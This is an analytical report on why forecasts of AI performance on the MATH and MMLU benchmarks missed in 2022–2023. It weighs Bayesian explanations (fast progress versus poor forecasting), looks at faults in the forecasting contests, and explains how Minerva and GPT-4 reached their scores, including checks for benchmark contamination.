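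A more extreme miss need not be stronger evidence of fast progress, either. Suppose a score was so high that sound forecasters would almost never miss by that much, while poor forecasters were still 5/3 as likely to do so under fast progress as under slow. The forecasters would then almost certainly be poor, and the probability of fast progress would be 42%, slightly lower than after the milder miss. The ratio among poor forecasters might rise with the size of the miss, which would raise that probability. But the size of a miss cannot settle the question without some estimate of how often poor forecasters would be that wrong if progress were slow.

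### When repeated misses add little

If the same forecasters miss a second time, and the two misses are independent given the pace of progress and the forecasters' quality, the chance of both misses in each of the four cases is the square of the chance of one. The probability of fast progress then rises to 56%, and that of poor forecasters to 97%.

The result depends heavily on how often poor forecasters would miss if progress were slow. Suppose they miss 40% of the time whether progress is fast or slow, perhaps because they enter their numbers carelessly. One miss then raises the probability of fast progress only from 30% to 35%, and all of that increase comes from the 11% chance that the forecasters are sound. A second miss lowers the probability to 32%, and a third lowers it to 31%. This is because each further miss makes it more likely that the forecasters are poor, and misses by such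 forecasters are no evidence about the pace of AI progress.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests of whether a number is prime. If a shared systemic failure is possible, more observations that agree can lower confidence in the hypothesis they seem to support. They also found that even surprisingly low rates of such failure make high confidence very hard to reach. If forecasts share a fault, a long list of beaten ones can therefore look like overwhelming evidence of fast progress when it isn't.

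The MATH and MMLU forecasts were not independent, because the same Hypermind crowd made both in the same weeks with the same software. If the crowd was poor on one question, it was probably poor on the other. The 56% already reflects this, because the calculation treats the crowd's quality as a single unknown. With two different crowds, each with its own 50% chance of being poor, the result would be 62%.

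Language models also set both records, so a forecaster who underestimated them in general would have guessed too low on both tests. The table uses the same invented probabilities to show how much this common cause could matter.

| How the two misses are related | Fast progress | Poor forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate crowds | 62% | 86% each |
| One crowd, with separate causes for each miss | 56% | 97% |
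| One crowd, with a single cause behind both half of the time | 48% | 90% |
| One crowd, always with a single cause behind both | 45% | 88% |

In the last row, the second miss adds no evidence because it was bound to follow the first. MATH and MMLU probably belong between the last two rows. Their misses were partly independent, since Gopher beat the MMLU forecast half a year before Minerva appeared. But both systems came from the same general advance in language models, so counting two full misses would overstate the evidence.

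A related mistake is to count each report of a miss as a new miss. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives exact rules for updating on reports that pass from one reader to the next. Reports of the same observation count once, and separate observations from one source are still dependent because they share that source's unknown reliability. Someone who reads about the MATH forecast in a blog post, a newsletter and a tournament discussion has still seen only one missed forecast.

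The calculation must also include successful forecasts. Only three of the six Hypermind forecasts that Steinhardt graded were misses. If we use the worked example's probabilities and treat the six forecasts as independent, the three misses alone would raise the probability of fast progress to 67%. Including the three results that fell within the forecast range lowers it to 44%, because fast progress should have produced more misses. The probability that the crowd were poor forecasters is 97%. Accurate predictions by other forecasters are also evidence about the pace of AI. For example, Epoch AI found that median forecasts of 2025 scores on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right.

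### When the fault is a belief about pace

This report has so far treated fast progress and poor forecasting as competing explanations, but some kinds of poor forecasting are errors about the pace of AI.

Suppose two forecasters both enter a median of 12.7% for MATH. The first believes that AI systems gain about six points a year on hard tests, and his entry reflects that belief. The second expects about 40%, but is short of time and copies the crowd's figure. When the record reaches 50.3%, the first has to change his mind about how fast AI improves, or at least about how fast it improves at mathematics. The second needs to take more care next time, but can keep his view of AI.

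The copied figure is an error of elicitation, the process of turning people's beliefs into stated probabilities. Weak incentives and restrictive software cause the same kind of error. Correcting these errors changes the forecast without changing any belief about AI. But correcting a belief that progress is slow means expecting faster progress, so "the forecasters were wrong" and "AI is faster than people thought" can describe the same discovery.

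The four probabilities can express the difference. Faulty elicitation produces misses at about the same rate whether progress is fast or slow. Forecasters who assume slow progress do well if it is slow and miss often if it is fast. The rows below change only the probabilities for poor forecasters.

| What makes the forecasters poor | Miss if AI is fast | Miss if AI is slow | Fast progress after one miss | Fast progress if they turn out to be poor |
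|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation only | 40% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| A mixture, as in the worked example | 50% | 30% | 45% | 42% |
| They assumed slow progress | 60% | 5% | 82% | 84% |

In the last row, explaining away is reversed. Learning that the forecasters were poor raises the probability of fast progress from 82% to 84%, while learning that they were sound lowers it to 72%. Wellman and Henrion note that confirming one cause can increase belief in another. It happens here because forecasts that assume slow progress miss mostly when progress is fast.

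The last row also shows when the argument about the 5% is right. If a crowd has ruled out fast progress, its 5% is the probability of the result in a slow world. Such a crowd is badly wrong about AI, and its miss is strong evidence of that. But the 5% may still be too low, because forecasters who assume slow progress can also misjudge the test. For example, they might overestimate how hard competition problems are for machines, which would cause a miss at any pace of progress.

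Statisticians face a similar choice when data contradict the assumptions of a Bayesian analysis. The analysis combines a prior, which expresses what people believed beforehand, with a sampling model, which describes how the data arise for each possible state of the world. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) point out in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* that priors should be obtained by elicitation, and that when such a prior conflicts with the data, the conflict reveals a problem with the elicitation.

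They think the right response depends on why the conflict arose. In their example, analysts base a prior on an earlier experiment, find that it conflicts with new data, and then discover that somebody misreported the earlier experiment. The analysts can properly correct the prior, even though the new data led them to check it. The equivalent for a forecaster would be finding that the software had cut off the upper end of his distribution.

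Nott and colleagues also show how to test for one kind of fault at a time. They embed the prior in a larger family with an adjustable parameter and ask how quickly the probability of the data would rise as the parameter moves. For example, if a forecast is bell-shaped and the result is z standard deviations above the median, the log of the result's probability density rises at a rate of z as the whole forecast shifts upward and z² − 1 as it widens, with both changes measured in standard deviations. A result two standard deviations too high gives rates of 2 for shifting and 3 for widening, so both changes would help. If a second result is two standard deviations too low, the rates sum to 0 for shifting and 6 for widening. Shifting the forecast upward means expecting faster progress, and widening it raises the chances of both very fast and very slow progress.

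Evans (2007), in *Comment*, describes two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The data may be surprising in every state of the world the model allows, or unsurprising in some state that the prior treated as improbable. The sampling model should be checked first, because asking whether the prior was at fault makes sense only if the model has passed its own check. Forecasters usually compare a result with the percentiles of a forecast, which does not distinguish between the two failures. Evans argues that the two can be separated even when the prior is informative, and Al Labadi and Evans, in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015), argue that separate checks show which failure occurred.

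This test gives different results for MATH and MMLU. Suppose a forecaster assumes that a record rises steadily at some unknown rate. The stepwise rise on MMLU fits a steady rate fairly well, though a faster one than he expected, so his mistake seems to be about pace. No steady rate fits MATH, where the whole year's gain came in a day, so he was wrong about how records move, and he may have been wrong about the rate too.

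The forecasters' own explanations help somewhat in telling the faults apart. Lifland did not blame the software for his miss on MATH, but he gave about a 40% chance that better software would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. By his account, elicitation may explain part of the MMLU miss.

### What the four combinations leave out

The calculations above assume that one of the four combinations is true. Updating only moves probability among them, so it would not reveal that all four were wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, make this objection to the common view of Bayesian learning as a contest among a fixed list of hypotheses. That view assumes that one hypothesis on the list is exactly true, but scientists usually know that all of them are false. Gelman and Shalizi recommend checking the winning model against the data,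 including features it did not need to fit.

In their example from American elections, they began with a model in which each state had its own leaning towards one party but income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that the effect of income was not the same everywhere. When they let it vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They did not use the probabilities of the competing models to discover this.

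Assuming a single pace for all of AI is a similar simplification. In 2022, language models beat their forecasts, while robustness to altered images fell short of its forecast. The combination of poor forecasters and fast AI best explains the MATH result, but it does not explain the image result. A better model would give each area its own pace and include how progress in different areas is related. Beaten forecasts on language tests would then be good evidence about language models and weaker evidence about AI in general.

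A forecaster can also set aside some probability for the chance that his whole picture has gone out of date. One formula for doing this appears in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022). The learner's new belief is a weighted average of two beliefs, one that adds the new observation to everything learned before, and one that starts again from scratch with only the new observation. The weight on starting again is

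γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = p / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the world has changed since the last observation, and S is how many times more probable the observation is for someone starting from scratch than for someone who keeps the old belief. If S is 20 and the prior chance of a change is 10%, the weight on starting again is 69%. If the chance of a change is only 1%, the weight is 17%. A forecaster who thinks AI progress often breaks its trends should therefore discard more of his old view after a miss than one who thinks such breaks are rare.

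### Fixing the probabilities in advance

The results of these calculations depend mostly on the probabilities for poor forecasters, and after the event it is easy to choose values that give the answer one prefers. Stating them beforehand prevents this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, did so in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, had disagreed about whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

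Yudkowsky gave the event a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of two, or one bit of evidence. No medal would favour Christiano by a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit. The two amounts differ because an unlikely event is much more informative when it happens than when it doesn't.

Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and that he would take it as general evidence that his error bars were too narrow. Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so he was treating the medal as twice as probable if transformative AI was due by 2040 as if it was not. For his overall probability of a medal to be 8%, those two probabilities must have been 12.8% and 6.4%. Both are low, but only the ratio between them is evidence about the pace of progress.

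A reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's would be far too much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. He replied that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, whereas the question was whose model of AI was right. A quick guess can be wrong even if the model behind it is good. He added that the other evidence about the two men was not independent of the bet. A market on the question later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

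The gold medals were much less informative by the time they arrived in July 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI systems were already performing at that level. In May 2025 Google had announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad, and older models seemed close to doing so. The new systems failed the hardest olympiad problem, which ruled out only extremely rapid progress. For someone who had followed the systems through the spring, a gold medal was likely whether progress was fast or slow, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Someone who had last looked in 2022 still needed to update a lot, but mostly because of progress in the years between, and adding the medal to those earlier results would count the same progress twice.

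## Was the miss the forecasters' fault?

In July 2022, as soon as he had the first results, Steinhardt suspected three reasons for the miss. The prizes may have been too small to make people work at their forecasts, the software may have kept their ranges too narrow, and the participants may have had the wrong skills. A year later, someone who had competed in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT suggested two more. The site showed people the current scores, which may have held their forecasts down, and the crowd forecast may have included old entries that nobody had revised.

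### Pay and effort

Steinhardt calculated that the prizes came to about $80 per participant for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly question. The average for 2022 was lower. If the six subjects shared that year's $3,000 equally, MATH had $500, or about $8 per participant. That does not pay for much time reading about language models, although the most accurate forecasters could expect more than the average.

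The fixed pool also meant that one participant's gain was another's loss. Lifland noticed that this gave people a reason not to share their thinking, and he saw very little discussion on the question pages. If somebody had a good reason to expect a jump on MATH, the others probably never heard it. The XPT, by contrast, rewarded persuasive arguments, and its superforecasters raised their MATH forecast after discussion.

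Steinhardt later wrote that his Hypermind forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or else were not trying hard enough. Nobody measured how long they spent on their forecasts, so low effort remains a guess.

### The cap on wide forecasts

The effect of the software is easier to estimate. Hypermind limited the standard deviation (a measure of width) of each forecast, and Lifland could see no reason why the limit varied between questions. In his notes on MMLU he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" As the earlier figures show, he thought better software might well have brought the MMLU result inside his range, but very probably not the MATH result.

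Some arithmetic on the crowd's forecasts supports him. If the forecasts were bell-shaped, the MMLU forecast, with its median of 57.1%, would need a standard deviation of about 6 points to put 67.5% at the 95th percentile. About 12% of its probability would then lie below the existing record of 49.8%, which is impossible because a record can't fall, but the curve is tolerable as an approximation. The MATH forecast would need a standard deviation of about 23 points to put 50.3% at the 95th percentile. It would then have 40% of its probability below the existing record of 6.9%, so no sensible forecaster would have entered it, even if the software had allowed it.

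A good MATH forecast needed to put most of the probability just above the current score and leave a small chance of something much higher. Metaculus lets users build such a forecast by adding several curves together, but Hypermind did not. Lifland had not reached Hypermind's width limit on MATH, but he said he would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined curves.

### Anchoring and stale entries

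The evidence that the displayed scores lowered forecasts is a hunch from one participant, who bet in a comment on *AI forecasting two years in* that the display anchored ignorant forecasters. The crowd's MATH forecast for 2022 does look anchored, since it was less than six points above the displayed score. But the same people, shown the same score, forecast 52% for 2025.

Anchoring should also have pulled down the forecast for adversarial CIFAR-10, but there the crowd was too optimistic. A record score never goes down, so the score displayed in 2021 was at most the 66.6% that systems had reached by June 2022, and the crowd's forecast of 70.4% was at least 3.8 points above it. Anchoring may have lowered the MATH forecast, but it did not keep the crowd close to current scores in general.

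Old entries cannot explain the misses of 2022, because people entered those forecasts within two months of each other. They could have affected the forecasts for 2023 if entries from the previous year stayed in the crowd forecast, but the participant who raised this did not know whether they had. If they did, they should have distorted the MATH forecast most, because the 2021 crowd had expected 21% in 2023, far below the record of 50.3% that already stood when the new forecasts came in. Yet Hypermind's new median was 64.1%, with a narrow range. On MMLU, old entries would have been harder to spot, and they could partly explain the low median there.

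Updating forecasts often does not guarantee accuracy either. Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that funds work on AI safety, cites an analysis of Metaculus questions about AI that found forecasts were less accurate on questions with more updates. This may be because hard questions attract more updates, since news about them keeps arriving.

### Steinhardt's reply

Steinhardt thought progress was surprising even after allowing for his three suspicions, and his best evidence was the forecast from the Samotsvety team. He paid the team a high hourly rate, and it used Elicit, a tool that allowed any distribution. Despite having better pay and software than the Hypermind crowd, the team still made a low forecast, with slower progress than the crowd expected. Its 75th percentile for 2026 was 50.3%, so its median for that year must have been lower, while the crowd's median was already 52% for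 2025.

This makes it unlikely that pay or software was the main cause of the MATH miss, but it does less to defend forecasters in general. Lifland, whose low forecast Steinhardt also cited, is a member of Samotsvety, so his forecast and the group's are not fully independent. Samotsvety may also have shared a mistake with the crowd that money could not fix, such as a wrong idea of how benchmark records change.

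Steinhardt also argued that machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the crowd, which suggested that the crowd did not lack obvious specialist knowledge. The crowd had expected faster progress than he did. He said he had expected somewhat faster progress than the median researcher, and some of his students thought the difference was large. If so, the median researcher would have been further from the result than he was.

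The researchers had not written their forecasts down. *Language models surprised us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports finding no similar advance predictions from other machine-learning researchers. Steinhardt's claim about his colleagues therefore rests on his impression of them. But if he is right, low expectations were common among the people who built these systems, which makes it harder to blame the miss on careless forecasters.

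### The missing base rate

Samotsvety, the crowd and the researchers may all have neglected how fast scores on new benchmarks usually rise. A reader of Steinhardt's post gave the example of LAMBADA, which tests whether a system can guess the last word of a passage. The best score was 7.3% in the paper that introduced the test, and 49% within a year. On MATH, the record went from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 15 months. The two increases closely resemble each other, but LAMBADA is a single case, and the reader picked it after seeing the MATH result.

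Steinhardt considered this question himself before making his next forecast. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he looked at how progress typically occurs on machine-learning datasets, and he allowed for early jumps and later slowdowns based on a 2021 chart of past benchmarks. On another benchmark he looked at, the score rose from 67% to 86% within a month or two and then took four months to pass 90%. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

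Forecasters in 2021 could have found much of this evidence, since models had already beaten GLUE and SuperGLUE within about a year of their release. But it was not obvious that MATH would be beaten as quickly. It was designed to be hard, and people remember the benchmarks that were beaten quickly better than the ones that lasted for years.

Forecasters also had reason to give wide ranges because there had been few attempts on MATH. The same reader recalled that the only results at the time came from GPT-2 with extra training and GPT-3 given a few examples, and that researchers had not yet tried more elaborate prompting. The score of 6.9% after two attempts mostly reflected how little anyone had tried. GPT-2 scored below 15% in nearly every subject and at nearly every difficulty level. It might have failed to understand the questions, or understood some of them but been too weak at arithmetic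 to finish. In the second case, better arithmetic alone would let it solve many more problems.

Suppose every problem takes five steps and a system must get all of them right. A system that gets each step right 59% of the time solves 0.59⁵, or about 7%, of the problems. At 87% per step, it solves 0.87⁵, or about 50%. Real problems differ in length and difficulty, but a low score on this kind of test can rise quickly without a comparable increase in the underlying skill.

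The reader thought, admittedly with hindsight, that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance. A much smaller change would have avoided the miss. Suppose a forecaster had kept the crowd's distribution but set aside a one in ten chance for a jump to a score between 20% and 80%, with every score in that range equally likely. The chance of a result above 50.3% would then be 10% × (80 − 50.3)/60, or about 5%, which puts the actual result at the 95th percentile. Setting aside one in five would put it at the 90th. Neither change would move the median by more than a point or two, so the forecast would still have looked far too low to anyone who compared only the medians.

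### Superforecasters and domain experts

Most of Hypermind's participants were not AI specialists, and the XPT offers a better test of whether that mattered. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which could easily have been chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

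On the four AI outcomes, however, the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Some of that advantage may have come from knowing about recent results rather than from better judgement. Within weeks of Minerva's result, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was still only 55%. If most of them had known that the record was already 50.3%, this forecast would have meant that they thought a further gain of five points in about two years was very unlikely, even though the record had just risen by 43 points. It is more likely that many of them were still working from the old record of about 7%. For a forecaster starting from that record, 55% was a fairly generous upper limit, since the Hypermind crowd's median for 2024 was 31%.

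Steinhardt reads the first-stage forecast as a sign of poorly calibrated intuitions. But if the superforecasters had not seen the Minerva paper, their mistake was not checking the current record, which is easy to do when answering a long list of questions on many subjects. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they had until 31 October 2022 to correct their forecasts, which were much higher by then.

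The superforecasters gave lower forecasts than the experts, whose ranges, measured from the median to the 95th percentile, were narrower but started from a higher median. This suggests that the superforecasters' mistake was setting their medians too low. Generalists often start from the current state of affairs and predict cautious departures from it, a habit that suits slow-moving questions but could have hurt them here. Selection may also have favoured the experts, since, as Steinhardt notes, those who take the trouble to register forecasts may be more accurate than their colleagues.

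Later writers treat the difference between the groups as fairly settled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes Metaculus and Steinhardt as the best calibrated and the Hypermind forecasters as the furthest off. It proposes using the records of different kinds of forecaster to help decide how much weight to give their longer-range forecasts. *Language models surprised us* likewise concludes that machine-learning researchers have improved while superforecasters have kept underestimating progress. Both draw on Steinhardt's grading, so neither adds new evidence.

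That grading rests on two benchmarks, and Hypermind came last only because of MMLU. The Metaculus crowd, which he ranked first, was not especially close on MATH either. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's median for June 2023 was 76.3%, with quartiles of 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was 69.6%, just below the lower quartile. Results fall below a good forecaster's lower quartile one time in four, but this miss makes the ranking look less firm than the review suggests. The XPT evidence for the experts is better, although it consists of four related outcomes.

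### Would a simple rule have done better?

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared XPT participants with two rules that need no knowledge of the subject. One assumes nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

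The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The rules do well on such questions almost automatically. MATH and MMLU were different, as the following table shows. The trends are straight lines through the records available when people made their forecasts, and the last forecast column gives Hypermind's median.

| Question | No change | Trend | Hypermind crowd | Result |
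|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 49.8% | About 51% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3% | 85.1% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5% | 78% to 88% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

In 2021 neither rule would have predicted the jump on MATH. The record had not moved between the benchmark's release in March and the opening of the contest in August, so both rules gave 6.9%. The crowd was closer than either rule on both tests. Critics therefore cannot blame the 2022 misses on the forecasters' failure to trust a simple formula, unless that formula was based on the history of other benchmarks.

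By 2022, the upward trend in MATH scores came from a single jump. Extending it for a year gave 85.1%, which was 15.5 points too high and a worse forecast than the Hypermind crowd's. Extending it further gives a score above 100% before the end of 2023. Capping the line at 100% would have given a better forecast for 2024 than the XPT experts' median of 80%, since the record was 94.8% by the start of 2025, but much of that accuracy comes from the cap.

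Extending the trend would have predicted the 2023 MMLU score better than the forecasters did. A straight line from the first results in 2020 gives about 78%, and one from August 2021 gives about 88%. Both are closer to the actual score of 86.4% than Hypermind's median forecast was. Progress had been steady, and the forecasters expected it to slow far more than it did.

### Which faults say nothing about pace?

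If a fault would have caused a miss about as often had AI been advancing slowly, the miss is not evidence about the pace of AI. The width cap, low pay, anchoring, stale entries and ignorance of a published result all come close to being faults of this kind. Ignorance of Minerva probably accounts for most of the superforecasters' first-stage error on MATH, and the width cap may account for much of the 2022 MMLU miss. None of these faults explains much of the 2022 MATH miss, when Samotsvety, which had neither the width cap nor low pay, expected even less progress than the crowd did.

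Hypermind's miss on MMLU in 2023 was probably the forecasters' fault, since the result did not greatly surprise Steinhardt or the Metaculus crowd. The miss therefore gives an informed person almost no reason to change their expectations of AI.

Neglect of base rates is harder to classify. If scores on new benchmarks often jump early on, the jump on MATH fit a pattern in machine learning that was already years old. Forecasters who had overlooked this pattern would learn that AI was moving faster than they thought, but would have no reason to think it had sped up.

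The miss is most informative about forecasters who entered low numbers because they believed AI was advancing slowly. Some forecasters certainly believed this. When Lifland published his contest forecasts, he wrote that he might generally expect slower progress than most people who worry about AI risk. In Epoch AI's analysis of forecasts for 2025, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI that can do human jobs better and more cheaply) before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But the Hypermind crowd left very little written reasoning, so we can't tell how many of its 60 to 70 members believed progress was slow and how many had never considered that the record might jump.

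## Where did the gains come from, and could they have been foreseen?

In March 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues warned that strong results on MATH would take new algorithms, not just bigger models. Their smallest model, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, and one 15 times larger scored 6.9%. If every fifteenfold increase in size kept adding 1.5 points, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The largest GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². A forecaster who read their paper that August therefore had good reason to expect slow progress.

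The warning was accurate about the effect of size alone. The same straight line predicts about 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM, a general language model of that size that Google published in April 2022, scored 8.8%. Less than three months later, Google's researchers reported 50.3% for Minerva, a version of PaLM.

### From 6.9% to 50.3%

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned PaLM into Minerva. They trained it further on scientific papers and on web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that earlier collections of web text had often discarded. They prompted it with four worked problems so that it would write out its steps before answering. For each problem, they had the largest model make 64 attempts and counted only its most common answer.

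Voting works because a problem has many more wrong answers than right ones, so a model's mistakes tend to be split among many different answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. The most common answer among 64 attempts will then almost always be correct.

Lewkowycz and colleagues ran the comparison at three model sizes. All the scores below are for MATH, and every prompt included the four worked solutions.

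| Parameters | PaLM | With technical text added | With technical text and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

How much of the gain came from size depends on the order in which the improvements are counted, because they reinforce one another. Along the bottom row, the large general model beat the old record of 6.9% by 1.9 points, the technical text added 24.8 and voting added 16.7, so size accounts for little of the gain. Starting instead from the smallest model, the technical text adds 12.6 points, voting adds 11.3, and moving to the largest model adds 24.9, which makes size the biggest cause. Greater size added 7 points to a model without technical training and 25 to a model that had both technical training and voting. The table probably understates the effect of size, since the largest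 model trained on only 26 billion tokens (word fragments) of the new material and the smallest on 164 billion.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of worked steps, because every column includes them. According to *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, writing out the steps raised PaLM's score on grade-school word problems by about 40 points, and its scores on other tasks by 5 to 25. But when Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-2 write out its steps in 2021, its accuracy on MATH fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes derailed the rest of the solution, and thought the technique might help once models wrote more reliably.

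### What forecasters could have known

When the Hypermind contest closed at the end of September 2021, the MATH paper had already reported that training on mathematical text helped about as much as making a model 130 times larger. Minerva later repeated the pattern at a larger scale, with its smallest version outscoring the largest PaLM. But the best result from this method in 2021 was 6.9%, and nothing in the MATH paper suggested that more and better text would add 25 points.

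The evidence for the other techniques came later. By July 2021, OpenAI researchers had shown that sampling many solutions and filtering them improves results, but only for computer programs. Lewkowycz and colleagues credit papers from December 2021 and the first half of 2022 for step-by-step answers, and a 2022 paper for majority voting. In September 2021, therefore, forecasters could expect larger models and more mathematical text, but they had no published evidence that worked steps would help rather than hurt on MATH. In the spring of 2022, a forecaster could have read published work on every ingredient while the record was still 6.9%.

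By then the record was also out of date. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, the latest model OpenAI offered to the public, and it scored 19.1%, above the crowd's median forecast of 12.7% for June 2022. If anyone had run that model on the whole test and published the score, the crowd's forecast would have been too low even without Minerva, although by a much smaller margin.

### The records of 2023

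The causes of the next year's gains are harder to trace, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) doesn't disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 70.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5. The best earlier score was 75.2%, from Flan-PaLM, a Google model with extra training. OpenAI tested the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, and showed it five sample questions before each test question.

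OpenAI foresaw part of GPT-4's performance. Its researchers trained small models in the same way as GPT-4 and measured each one's loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next word. They fitted the curve L = aCᵇ + c, where L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training, and extended it to GPT-4. The prediction was very accurate, even though the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. A similar curve predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, although the researchers left out the 15 hardest and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. OpenAI also warns that some abilities remain hard to predict. Still, it could use its own small test runs to forecast things that the public on Metaculus and Hypermind had to guess.

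Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) set the new record on MATH in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained the GPT-4 base model further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and taught it to write its solutions one step per line. They then built a second model to choose among many attempted solutions. It learned to estimate the chance that each step was right from 800,000 steps that people had labelled correct, incorrect or neutral. It multiplied these estimates together, so a solution with steps at 90%, 90% and 50% would score about 40%. Picking the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of the problems.

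Steinhardt counted only 69.6%, the result without the second model, because the contest's rules did not allow training on MATH's test problems. To have enough material for labelling, Lightman and colleagues had moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the second model's training data. They disclosed this and tested on the remaining 500, which were not in that training data.

### Steinhardt's list

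In July 2022, Steinhardt listed improvements likely to raise MATH scores, and in the summer of 2023 he estimated how many percentage points each had contributed.

| Source of improvement | Expected in July 2022 | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to choose among many attempts | 8 easily, up to 25 | About 10, but disqualified |
| More training on mathematical text | About 5 | −1, because there was less of it |
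| Better step-by-step answers | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A model with more training text for its size | 4, if someone paid for it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2, if someone built it | 5 |
| More training text to go with a larger model | Not on the list | 2 |

He expected a total gain of 21 points if a large organisation tried to improve the record, with a one in four chance of less than 14 and a one in five chance of more than 28. The actual gain was 19.3. He expected too much from mathematical text and too little from the larger model, but these errors partly cancelled out. He had doubted that anyone would soon build an effective checker for problems as varied as those in MATH, but Lightman and colleagues did so within the year.

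The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Its allowed items add up to 18 points, slightly less than the real gain, but Steinhardt calls them guesses. The 5 points for a larger model assume that GPT-4 is larger than Minerva, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The 8 points for better step-by-step answers come from the training that taught GPT-4 to write one step per line. Lightman and colleagues meant this training only to set the format, but Steinhardt suspects it also improved accuracy, because a similar method raised another model's score on grade-school problems from 74% to 82%.

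One item on Steinhardt's list rested on an observation about Minerva. When the 62-billion-parameter version attempted each problem 256 times, at least one attempt was right, with sound reasoning, on at least 68% of the problems, but the majority vote was right on only 43.4%. He guessed that the first figure was around 80% for the largest version. Anyone who could pick out the right attempts could therefore have achieved much of the next year's progress.

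For MMLU, he expected general improvements to language models to matter most, and they did. He gave a 65% chance that someone would combine the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, and a 20% chance that a system that looks up facts would set the record. GPT-4 set it without looking anything up or writing out its steps. Google had already published a Flan-PaLM score of 75.2% in October 2022, above the Hypermind crowd's median forecast of 72.5%.

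### Had the models seen the questions?

A model can score well because the test questions, or their answers, were in its training text. Researchers call this contamination. Both tests are vulnerable to it because many of their questions are online.

Lewkowycz and colleagues checked in three ways whether Minerva had memorized its answers. They took 100 problems that Minerva had solved with the largest majorities among its sampled answers and searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for close matches, but found none. They rewrote 20 problems with new wording or new numbers, and Minerva did about as well as before. They also discarded the answers that most resembled the official solutions, and accuracy barely changed. These checks are small, and the search did not cover all of Minerva's training text, but none of them found evidence of memorization. Minerva's largest version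 also scored 65% on Poland's national mathematics exam. The paper's sample question comes from the May 2022 exam, four months after Google collected the web pages.

The evidence for the 2023 MATH record is less reassuring. Lightman and colleagues tested their system on 234 exam questions that appeared after GPT-4's training data was complete. On the 84 from the AMC 10 and 12, two of the competitions that supplied problems for MATH, voting got 32.8% right and the second model raised this to 53.2%, compared with 69.6% and 78.2% on MATH. The gap may come partly from memorised problems and partly from difficulty, since MATH also includes easier problems from a contest for younger pupils and harder ones from a later round, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

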